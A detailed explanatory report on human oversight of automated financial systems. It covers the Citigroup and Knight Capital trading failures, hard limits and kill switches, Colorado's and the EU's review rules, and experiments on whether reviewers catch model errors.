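On paper this was human-in-the-loop trading, with two approvals before any order reached the market. In practice both approvals were nominal.

### Why no hard limit stopped the rest

The main hard limit was $2 billion for each share order, so a basket of 349 orders could reach almost $700 billion without breaking it. The bank's New York desk had used a hard limit on whole baskets since 2013, which was $4 billion by 2022, but London had none. According to the FCA, such a limit would have cancelled the entire order.

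Two other controls could have helped. One blocked orders larger than 95% of a share's average daily trading volume, but only those that bypassed the execution algorithms. The other suspended sales of a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it afterwards. This second control suspended only eight orders on the day of the trade.

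Citigroup corrected all of this within two weeks. It cut the limit on each order to $250 million, returned the price control to 5%, extended the volume limit and gave London a basket limit of $4 billion. The basket limit is still 69 times what the trader meant to sell. A trader who typed one extra zero and entered $580 million would probably see only soft warnings again. But a much lower hard limit would interfere with legitimate trades, because the client's trade that morning had created an exposure of about $1.1 billion. The bank still depends on a person to read the warnings for baskets between the normal size and the hard limit.

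### Fourteen minutes with nobody stopping it

The bank also had people monitoring orders. The team that normally monitored internal traders was on leave. At 08:48, eight minutes before the trader sent the order, it handed its duties to a desk that usually looked after external clients. Within six seconds, the execution system displayed 284 alerts to that desk about unusually large orders, all traceable to one trader. Nobody escalated them. Staff were answering clients' questions about the falling market, and were phoning trading desks and reading newswires to find the cause.

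A second team monitored for disorderly trading, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. When nobody replied, it followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake at 09:07 while checking that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. The risk system should have shown a positive position of about $1.1 billion, but it showed a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly. Cancelling the order took several attempts and wasn't finished until 09:10:30. If the pace of sales was steady, the bank sold about another $300 million of shares in that time.

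### The fines

The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 for breaching its principles on skill, care and diligence (Principle 2) and on management and control (Principle 3). It also found a breach of MAR 7A.3.2, which requires suitable trading limits and systems that prevent erroneous orders. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined Citigroup another £33,880,000 under its Fundamental Rules 2, 5 and 6, which are similar to the FCA's principles, and its algorithmic trading rules 2.1 and 2.2(2), which also require proper testing and monitoring. Both fines were reduced by 30% because Citigroup settled.

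Germany's regulator, BaFin, fined the bank's German subsidiary €12,975,000. The subsidiary had outsourced the monitoring of its algorithmic trading to London but remained responsible for it, according to Markets Media's *German Regulator Fines Citi for Fat Finger Trades* (2024).

FStech's *Citigroup fined record £61.6m for trading control failures* reports that Citigroup attributed the case to an "individual error". One person did type the number into the wrong field, but the regulators responded that people will make such mistakes and a bank has to plan for them. The Prudential Regulation Authority treated the failings as worse because both it and the bank's own auditors had repeatedly criticised the bank's controls since 2018.

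### Knight Capital and the emails nobody read

Ten years earlier, a software fault did far more damage at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The facts come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The old code on that server included a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight had later disabled part of the function, so it no longer registered when a customer's order was complete. On 1 August the function started running again and kept sending orders. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

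Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". The market did not open until 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and employees generally did not read them. Unlike Citigroup's trader, who had to click something to get past the warnings, Knight's employees did not have to respond.

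When the market opened, senior employees saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alerts, and exceeding the limit did not stop orders. Engineers tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and the old function then started running on those servers too.

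The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block certain orders before they reach the market, including orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits and orders that look wrong because of their price, size or duplication. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. A screen that shows positions after the trades have happened cannot satisfy the rule, however closely someone watches it. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under the rule.

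### Limits that one person cannot lift

Neither case involved machine learning. Citigroup's algorithm followed a schedule based on past trading volumes, and Knight's router ran ordinary code. The lessons about limits also apply to AI that trades or makes payments, because a cap on the total works the same way whether the error comes from a typing mistake, an old function or a model's strange decision. A cap may matter more for AI, since nobody can list in advance every way a model might fail.

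ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, published guidance on such limits in February 2026, after a review prompted by the 2022 crash. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) is not binding, but it interprets binding rules. Under these rules, trading is algorithmic if software sets the price, timing or another parameter of an order, even if a person authorises every order. A firm therefore cannot avoid the rules by adding a human step, as it sometimes can with Article 22 of the GDPR.

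ESMA considers hard limits mandatory. Traders should not be able to override them, even with somebody else's consent, unless the firm first reviews the limit itself with its risk and compliance staff. Nor should they be able to get around a limit by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. A limit is also not hard if traders can simply change it. At Citigroup, traders in another business changed the maximum size in a quoting system about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval, and did not know that they needed it. (Only 31 of the changes were increases.)

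For an AI agent that pays invoices, this suggests a hard limit on each payment and another on the day's total. With only a $10,000 limit per payment, an agent that paid the same $10,000 invoice 1,000 times would send out $10 million. A daily limit of $200,000 would stop it after 20 payments. The total should include payments the agent has ordered but the bank has not yet made, because Knight's position limits ignored outstanding orders. If the software cannot calculate the total, payments should also stop. Neither the agent nor the employee who runs it should have access to the limit settings, for the same reason that Two Sigma's researchers should not have been able to change live models alone.

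Someone must also be responsible for the limits. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten trading firms it examined. However, some firms had not clearly defined who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff barely understood how they worked.

### Warnings that need an answer

Soft limits should cover actions that are unusual but sometimes right. ESMA recommends requiring traders to do something active to dismiss a warning, such as entering the order's details again. If Citigroup's software had required the trader to re-enter the quantity, the trader would probably have typed 58 million a second time. Entering 58 million as the dollar value instead would have exposed the mistake, because the software could have compared that figure with the basket's real value.

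For moderately unusual orders, a written reason may be enough, provided that somebody later reads a sample of the reasons. Review by a second person makes more sense for an order ten times the usual size, or a large first payment to a new recipient. That person should start from the client's request or the original invoice, because if they check the same faulty field as the first reviewer, they will approve the same error.

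These safeguards work only if warnings are rare. A firm can expect a proper check if it asks for a second approval on two or three of every 100 orders, but if it asks for one on 60, both people will soon be clicking through pop-ups without checking the orders. ESMA also wants repeated soft warnings to alert monitoring staff, so 646 warnings at once would reach someone other than the trader who triggered them.

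### The power to stop

EU and UK rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have what the FCA calls "kill functionality", the ability to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately. This only helps if the people monitoring the system use it. Both Citigroup's and Knight's systems kept trading while staff looked for the cause, in the news at Citigroup and in the code at Knight. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

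It makes sense to pause the system first and investigate afterwards. The employee monitoring it should be able to do this without a manager's permission and without knowing what is wrong. Anyone covering the shift needs the same power and the training to use it. ESMA expects a firm that rents its algorithm to be able to suspend trading without the supplier's consent. Restarting can require two people, since a delay at that point is usually less dangerous.

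Stopping a system can also do harm by leaving a client's order half finished or a bank only partly hedged, so a firm should decide in advance which systems it can halt outright and which it has to wind down. It should also run drills to find out how long stopping takes. In May 2021, a stock exchange noticed that Citigroup was sending it about 600 orders a second for one share, and the bank needed 18 minutes to stop them.

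People will rarely react fast enough to be the only safeguard. At Knight's rate of loss, a three-minute response would have cost about $30 million, so the software should pause itself when it reaches a hard limit and let people decide whether it may continue. Payments need more caution than trades, because a bank can buy back shares it sold by mistake, though at a cost, but may never recover money from a fraudster. Holding an AI agent's largest payments for an hour would give someone time to use the stop button before the money is sent.

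## Colorado and the EU AI Act: duties of human review written into law

The Earnest settlement and the Schufa judgment leave lenders to work out what a human reviewer should do. Colorado and the European Union have now set out part of this in legislation. Colorado's law defines "meaningful human review" and lets customers refused on or after 1 January 2027 ask for it. The EU's AI Act requires companies to build and run certain systems so that people can supervise them. Its duties for credit scoring and some insurance pricing were postponed and now begin on 2 December 2027.

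### Which decisions Colorado covers

Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The new act, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, leaves out the old one's duty of reasonable care, impact assessments and mandatory risk-management programmes, according to Davis Polk. It consists mostly of rights for individual customers.

The new statute, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions in seven areas, including financial or lending services and insurance. It covers any technology that processes personal data and computes a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output that helps someone decide about a person. The technology doesn't have to use machine learning, so a scorecard with hand-picked weights, like Earnest's first one, would count.

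The state's Department of Law, which the attorney general heads, adopted detailed rules in November. They expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A borrower who loses her job years after getting a loan and asks for lower payments may therefore have rights if software recommends refusing her. USFN's *Colorado Recalibrates AI Compliance Rules*, written for the mortgage servicing industry, warns that such disputes could delay whatever process is under way. A borrower facing foreclosure may raise a dispute to get that delay.

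The act has two important limits. First, worse terms count as an adverse outcome only if they are reasonably likely to materially limit, delay or effectively deny the customer's access, or otherwise fundamentally alter it. A student who pays 6% instead of 5% may get no rights under the act, because she still has her loan. Second, the act excludes technology used for fraud prevention and money-laundering controls, so it probably wouldn't cover Bank of America's filter. But the exclusion ends with the words "required under state or federal law", and a court could decide that it applies only to controls that a law requires.

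### What a refused customer can ask for

A lender must tell customers about a covered system before using it, and a prominent public notice is enough. After refusing a customer, the lender has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's part in it in plain language, and to explain the customer's rights.

US lenders already send adverse action notices, and Colorado accepts the same notice if it also contains what the state requires. A notice that gives only "too much debt" as the reason would not qualify, because it doesn't explain the score's role in the decision. The lender can add a short statement that it used an automated system and explain how to find out more.

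The customer can then ask how to correct inaccurate data. She cannot demand a correction of the score itself, since the act exempts opinions, predictions and scores. She can also ask for meaningful human review, which the statute defines by what the reviewer can do and does. The reviewer must:

- have authority to approve, modify or override the decision
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
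- have training for the job
- not "default to the system output"
- have enough information to understand the system's purpose, limitations, types of input and main factors.

Primary evidence presumably means the customer's bank statements or tax return rather than the model's summary of them. The developer must give the lender instructions for human review and describe the system's known limitations. This information partly addresses the problem in the Schufa case, where a bank's reviewer could only follow or ignore a score, though developers can still withhold trade secrets.

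The statute's weakest wording is in the right to a review, which applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If a review takes 40 minutes and the reviewer costs $60 an hour, each review costs $40. A lender could hardly call that unreasonable for a $15,000 loan, but a shop might for a $200 credit line that earns it $15 a year. PYMNTS reports that the adopted rules set out when a company can decline a review.

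The rules also add deadlines. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a hiring newsletter that quotes the adopted text, lists 15 days to answer a request for more information, ten days to confirm a request for review and 45 days to complete the review. Under the rules, AI "may not assist" in the review. A reviewer who asks a language model to summarise six months of bank statements would seem to break that rule, even if he then makes up his own mind.

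### When a person's judgement takes a decision outside the law

These rights exist only if the system "materially influences" the decision, which means its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. This threshold is much lower than the one in Schufa, where the lender had to draw "strongly" on the score.

The adopted rules, as Staney quotes them, presume material influence if the system produces a score, ranking, classification or recommendation about a person and the company reviews it before or during the decision. The presumption therefore applies when a loan officer sees that the system has marked a file "refuse" before deciding on the loan.

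The lender can rebut this presumption with evidence that the officer independently analysed substantial information other than the score, and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. Evidence that the company has departed from the system's output also helps, but a lender without an override log would struggle to produce it. The rules give the example of a hiring manager who interviews candidates and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies to her, but she can probably rebut it if she can document her review.

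Keeping the officers' refusals outside the act may not be worth the effort. In the first loan example, the software refuses 300 of every 1,000 applicants by itself and sends 150 to officers. If the officers refuse 90 of those, the lender has 390 refusals and could keep at most 90 of them outside the act, and it would need evidence for each. It has to build the notices and the review process for the other 300 anyway. Most lenders would probably do better to send all 390 applicants the same notice and keep the evidence for disputes.

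### Banks, insurers and the attorney general

The statute has no exemption for banks. The American Financial Services Association, which represents consumer lenders, objected in *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) that the statute covers routine processes that federal law already governs.

Insurers subject to Colorado's separate law on algorithms and outside consumer data count as complying with the act in their insurance business. The act's duties also mostly do not apply to organisations covered by the federal health privacy law HIPAA, which include health insurers. The act would therefore not give a patient with a claim like those in the Cigna case a right to human review.

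Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, he must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action if he thinks a fix is possible, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Customers get no new right to sue. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee. With so little extra staff, the office will probably depend on complaints.

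Enforcement is also on hold. The AI company xAI challenged the 2024 act in federal court, and the court granted a stay on 27 April 2026 at the joint request of xAI and the attorney general, according to the National Law Review, which adds that the new act makes many of xAI's claims moot. Staney wrote on 3 December that the stay would last until two weeks after the judge rules and the adopted rules were not yet final.

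### What industry and consumer groups objected to

Lenders complained most about the timetable. AFSA (2026) warned in September that companies could have two months or less between the final requirements and the start date, which it considered too short to train reviewers and set up record-keeping. The department adopted the rules on 19 November, 43 days before the law takes effect.

The department replied that the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, answered for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that such a promise does not bind anyone later, and asked for at least twelve months. He has a point about the promise, but the statutory definition of a meaningful review has not changed since May, so a lender could have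 started training reviewers long before it knew the exact deadlines.

A second objection was that the law covers too much. CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, contrasted the law's "non-de minimis" test with California's rules, which apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decisions. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a Californian business falls outside those rules if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. The broader test is easier to defend because a covered lender can keep using its model and mainly has to give refused customers an explanation and a review of the decision.

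SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, wanted the department to recognise that software does not influence a decision when it only sorts cases for human review. That seems fair for an applicant in the middle band who reaches an officer with no recommendation attached. But the same sorting also determines which applicants never reach an officer, and an exception for sorting would need to exclude their cases.

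The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* asked for objective signs of meaningful human involvement and suggested several that concern the reviewer's authority. The department supplied a list that also includes how much time the reviewer had and what they examined, which are harder to show with a job description than authority is.

By contrast, EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in urging stronger rules, and it testified at the October hearing. The statute limits what any rule could achieve for these groups, because the department cannot create a right to sue or remove the statute's words about commercial reasonableness. The exemption for scores is a smaller loss than it seems, because a customer can hardly prove that her estimated chance of repaying is wrong, whereas she can prove that a debt is not hers.

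### Why the EU treats credit scores as high-risk

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which Annex III lists by purpose. The list includes AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit scores, and AI for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. According to the Act's preamble, a credit score can determine access to money and to essentials such as housing, electricity and telecommunications, and may perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. For insurance, the preamble cites the effect on people's livelihoods and the danger of financial exclusion.

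The categories are narrow. They do not include car insurance or loans to companies. The category for risk assessment and pricing probably does not cover software that refuses claims under an existing health policy, as Cigna's did, because refusing a claim is neither of these in the usual sense.

The credit category explicitly excludes AI used to detect financial fraud. The exception depends on the system's purpose, so if a bank buys one product that estimates both the chance of a forged identity and the chance of default, the default estimate is still a credit assessment.

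The Act also covers less technology than Colorado's statute. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so the Act may not cover a simple hand-made scorecard, even though a refusal based on one does just as much harm.

### Articles 14 and 26: the system and the firm

Article 14 concerns design, and the duty to comply with it falls on the *provider*, the company that develops the system or puts its name on it. The people assigned to oversee the system must be able to:

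- understand its capacities and limitations, and notice when it behaves oddly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in a particular case
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Citigroup's order screen shows why this belongs in the design, since training cannot correct a field that displays the wrong number. Awareness of automation bias differs from the other items on the list because a provider cannot make people heed a warning about it.

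Article 26 sets out the duties of the *deployer*, here the bank that uses the system. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If the bank has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend its use and inform the provider. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. A bank that builds its own scoring model is both provider and deployer.

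Neither article requires a person to approve each decision. Human-on-the-loop supervision can satisfy both, and a bank could refuse 300 applicants automatically if a competent person watches the results and can step in. (Whether it may do so without any human involvement is a question for Article 22 of the GDPR.)

The EU postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, after the European Commission argued that the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready. Consumer and digital rights groups opposed the delay. A system already in use on the new date is exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, which gives lenders some reason to install a model before then and avoid redesigning it.

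### One refused loan under both laws

In this example, the lender refuses the applicant who scored 604 after the officer agrees with the recommendation to refuse. The refusal comes on 1 February 2028, when both laws apply, and the example assumes that Colorado can enforce its own. One of the debts in her file belongs to someone else with a similar name.

In Colorado, she must receive the explanation by 2 March. If she asks for a review on 6 March and the deadlines run from her request, the lender has to confirm the request by 16 March and finish the review by 20 April, 79 days after the refusal. By then she may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. The reviewer can remove the wrong debt and reconsider the refusal. Given the ban on AI assistance, it is less clear whether he can run the corrected data through the model again, so he should probably decide from the documents.

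In the EU, the bank must tell the borrower that it uses a high-risk system. Article 86 of the AI Act also entitles her to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if she asks, but sets no deadline for providing it. The Act does not let her demand a review. That right comes from other laws, mainly the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026. The directive lets borrowers request human intervention, including a review of the decision, whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing of their data, so it covers her even though an officer made the decision.

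| | Colorado | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What brings the loan under the law | The score affected the outcome | The system's purpose is to assess creditworthiness |
| Before the decision | A public notice | Trained overseers, monitoring, and an assessment of effects on fundamental rights |
| After the refusal | An explanation within 30 days | An explanation on request |
| Human review | On request, if commercially reasonable | Only through other EU laws |
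| Records | Three years | System logs for at least six months |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Usually the national financial supervisor, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

The difference matters most when an error affects many people. Suppose a software update misreads one field and wrongly puts 200 applicants below the cut-off. If 5% of them ask for a review, a Colorado lender's staff will correct ten decisions, but the act's review procedure does not require them to look for the other 190. Article 26 requires a European bank to monitor the system, so somebody should notice the jump in refusals. But monitoring the approval rate would not reveal that one debt in this woman's file belongs to someone else. A lender needs both kinds of review, and neither law alone requires both.

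### Model-risk guidance and the UK's new rules

US bank supervisors treat human review as a matter of the bank's own safety. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. The new guidance keeps the central idea of "effective challenge", meaning that informed people who did not build the model examine it critically and have enough influence to get it changed. Such a review would have helped at AXA Rosenberg, where nobody independently checked the programmers' code.

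The new text does not set enforceable standards, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing. It covers a conventional credit model but not a language model that drafts the loan officer's recommendation, although the bank's general duty to manage its risks still applies.

The UK has loosened its rules on automated decisions but kept the customer's right to human intervention. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. They put the test of meaningful human involvement into the statute, and anyone applying it must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

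A British lender can make solely automated decisions without showing that automation is necessary for a contract or that the customer explicitly consented. Tighter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as health information. The lender must still tell the customer about the decision and offer GDPR-style safeguards, including human intervention. It could therefore refuse the applicant with 604 points automatically, as long as a person is available to intervene when she objects. Unlike a lender in Colorado, it cannot deny her a review because one would be commercially unreasonable.

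## Do human reviewers catch the system's errors? The experiments

Colorado's act and the EU AI Act are both based on the assumption that a trained person with enough information and authority will notice when software gets a decision wrong. Researchers have tested that assumption in laboratories and at lenders. They found that people tend to improve on a model's decisions when they have information the model lacked or can check its output against a document. Otherwise, they may make an accurate model's decisions worse.

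Suppose software refuses 1,000 loan applicants and 50 of the refusals are wrong. A reviewer overturns 30 of the 50, but she also overturns 4% of the 950 correct refusals, approving 38 people who will not repay. The number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 58. A lender might accept that if a wrongful refusal does more harm than a default, but it won't notice the increase if it counts only the 30 corrections.

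### Loan specialists with an accurate model

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, had 149 US loan specialists judge real applications to the lender Home Credit. The researchers knew which borrowers had repaid on time. The specialists had an average of 12 years' experience and earned a fixed fee plus ten cents for each correct decision.

Each specialist decided five sets of ten applications, in random order. For one set they saw only the application. For another they also saw a model's estimate, from 0 to 100, of the chance that the applicant would repay. For the other three they learned only whether the estimate was above a threshold of 30, 50 or 70.

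| Who decided | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nobody (approve every application) | 66% |
| Specialist alone | About 68% |
| Specialist with the full estimate | About 70% |
| Specialist told whether the estimate was above 50 | 74% |
| Model alone | 82% |

The full estimate helped specialists so little that the gain could be due to chance. Those who saw it did about 12 percentage points worse than the model because they departed from the model in the wrong cases. Specialists did better with a simpler signal such as "above 50", perhaps because they read it as a recommendation, while a score of 55 leaves room for doubt. The simpler signal also made them about 7% faster.

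However, the experiment gave the specialists little chance to contribute. The model already had all the information on the form they saw, and they could not phone the applicant or ask for a pay slip. Home Credit had also approved all these applicants, so the results may not apply to people a lender would normally refuse.

In a randomised experiment in car lending, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (*Rise of the Machines*, 2025) found that algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. The two performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on risky and complex ones. This counts against sending difficult middle-band cases to loan officers. But the experiment compared people with software, and officers might do better if they could see the software's recommendation.

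### What loan officers can add

Officers have done better in field experiments. Costello, Down and Mehta studied lenders that were businesses letting their customers pay later, and gave half of them a slider for adjusting an automated system's credit assessment. Credit risk fell more on average among lenders with the slider, especially for private clients without social media accounts, according to the summary in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The system presumably had less data on those clients.

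Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, varied how much information loan evaluators had and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. Evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone. By contrast, Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had earlier found few studies in which people working with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone, even when the AI gave explanations.

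Lu explained the gains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The algorithm was already very accurate, so the gains came from a few corrections, and too much disagreement made decisions worse. Seeing the algorithm's reasons barely changed how often evaluators disagreed with it, but helped them choose the right cases in which to disagree. They looked for reasons that contradicted each other or did not fit the file, such as a refusal where most of the reasons listed favoured the applicant. The evaluators refused fewer qualified borrowers without approving significantly more who defaulted.

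In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang report a similar result from a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators there made the best decisions when they had both plentiful information and the machine's explanations, and the combination reduced gender bias.

Chen and colleagues' own study, which is not an experiment, shows what officers know that a model may not. A Chinese lender to small businesses used an AI model with more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend and on what terms. An officer then met the applicant online for about half an hour and made the final decision. The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024.

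The officers' decisions earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan. Chen and colleagues' estimates of what the AI's terms would have earned range from 12,109 to 13,377 yuan, so the officers either added about 1,000 yuan per loan or lost about 200. On either estimate, they failed to add profit on more than 40% of the loans. The study leaves out applicants whom the officers refused, so it cannot show how many of them were good borrowers.

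It is more useful for explaining when officers help. They added more value when their notes contained information from the meeting, for example that a borrower involved in a lawsuit was the plaintiff, or that a client's son would help pay the interest. They added less when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. Officers who shared a home town with the borrower also added less, by about 1% of the amount lent. Talking to the applicant therefore gives officers both better information and more opportunity for favouritism.

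### Overseers who had a warning about discrimination

Regulators also expect human review to prevent discrimination. The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether it does in a 2023 experiment with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment.

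The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. In the lending game, each received a small sum that tripled, then chose how much to pay back. In the hiring game, they added up numbers. The researchers used the results to train a "generic" model, which used gender and nationality, and a "fair" one, which did not.

The professionals then made twelve choices, each between two applicants, either alone or with one of the models. They earned more if a chosen applicant repaid more or added faster. Those with the generic model were explicitly warned that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

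The professionals followed neither model closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they followed the fair model no more often than the generic one. Despite this override rate of about 45%, the generic model, which favoured men and Germans, still changed the outcome. Professionals deciding alone had favoured women, while those with the generic model discriminated against women and Italians. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

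Some of this was *selective overriding*, rejecting recommendations that conflict with one's own preferences. Professionals who had said they preferred a type of applicant chose that type more often, whatever the model recommended. However, these prejudices had no more influence with a model than without one. The professionals did not reliably correct the generic model's prejudices.

Participants had only a few euros at stake, and a banker might take more care over a real loan. But working for an employer may not make her decisions fairer. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override the system, which Earnest's underwriters largely lacked. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

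### Explanations that persuade

Large language models can write a fluent explanation for almost any recommendation, including a wrong one. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high school graduates to judge an AI's answers to science and maths problems that most of them could not solve. Each person saw four correct and four incorrect answers. There were 25 people in each of five groups, of which three matter most here:

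| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accurate judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The answer and arguments for it | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60% |

One-sided arguments made people more willing to accept every answer, right or wrong. Arguments on both sides made them slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of five percentage points is about five answers.

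*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a much larger benefit from one kind of explanation. People answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. They scored 48.5% when they saw only the model's answer and 72.5% when they also saw a written explanation. They correctly answered 47.5% of the questions that the model got wrong.

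This is probably because an LSAT question contains the facts needed to check an argument about it. A forecast about a person is harder to check. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that analysis written by a language model did not significantly change how accurately people predicted others' income or whether offenders would reoffend. A loan officer who reads a memo predicting default is in much the same position, unless the memo points to something he can verify.

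A trial with debt collection cases tested explanations of that kind. When a borrower does not respond to a lawsuit, a US court can rule against her by default, but must first check that the creditor has proved its claim. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases. Half had an AI assistant that recommended an answer on each legal requirement and linked it to highlighted passages in the creditor's own documents.

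The assistant raised accuracy from about 88% to 94% and cut the time per requirement by 26%. The students caught most of its mistakes, but sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a question that unaided students answered correctly. The assistant did not help students notice when a file failed to prove who owned the debt, which both groups caught in only three of six reviews.

### Why reviewers miss errors

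*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate. People anchored on the score, starting from it and adjusting too little. In some conditions, their decisions also became more racially unequal.

Anchoring is only one cause of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points to psychological research on motivation, the organisation and the context of the work, all of which the employer largely controls. Yet the AI Act makes the provider responsible for awareness of the bias, even though the bank decides how much time an officer has for each file.

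Even conscientious reviewers struggle when errors are rare. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises the well-documented finding that people are more likely to miss a signal the rarer it is and the longer they have been monitoring for it. A more accurate model can therefore make its reviewer less effective. Suppose an officer reads 50 files a day. If the software is wrong in one of every 20, he has two or three errors a day to find. If it is wrong in one of every 1,000, he has about one a month, and by then he may have stopped expecting any.

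*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a similar problem among people overseeing an AI agent. Some of the agent's work contained defects that caused no visible failure. People fixed 12 of 24 such defects when the defective task came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that a visible failure makes reviewers careful only briefly.

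Participants were often highly confident after missing a defect, and seeing the results of earlier rounds did not make their confidence more accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), describing what appears to be the same study of 36 people and a coding agent, attributes the misses to participants running generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal the particular fault. A loan officer makes the same mistake if he confirms that every box on a form is filled in but never compares the listed debts with the credit report.

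Lack of time causes errors even without AI. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had ruled for the creditor. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. The court's lawyers check more than a dozen requirements in an average of four minutes per case, which is far longer than the 1.2 seconds alleged at Cigna but still too short to catch every error.

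### Changes to the reviewer's job

Some experts recommend that reviewers make their own judgement before seeing the software's, since people cannot anchor on a number they have not seen. But Dreyfuss and Hoong varied the order of the information and whether specialists gave an estimate before seeing all of it, and neither made a systematic difference. A lender may still want to record the officer's first judgement, since it shows whether the score changed the officer's mind.

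The evidence for giving reviewers feedback is weaker than one might expect. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study wanted to know whether their decisions had been right. But in an experiment that the Centre's researchers described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Lenders also receive repayment data late, and never receive it for applicants they refused.

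A firm can also plant test cases with known errors among the real ones. None of the lending experiments tried this. The results in *Looks Fine to Me* suggest that one planted error a week would not keep reviewers alert, because the effect of finding it could fade after the next correct file. The firm could still use the tests to measure how many errors its reviewers miss, which it can't judge from how confident they are.

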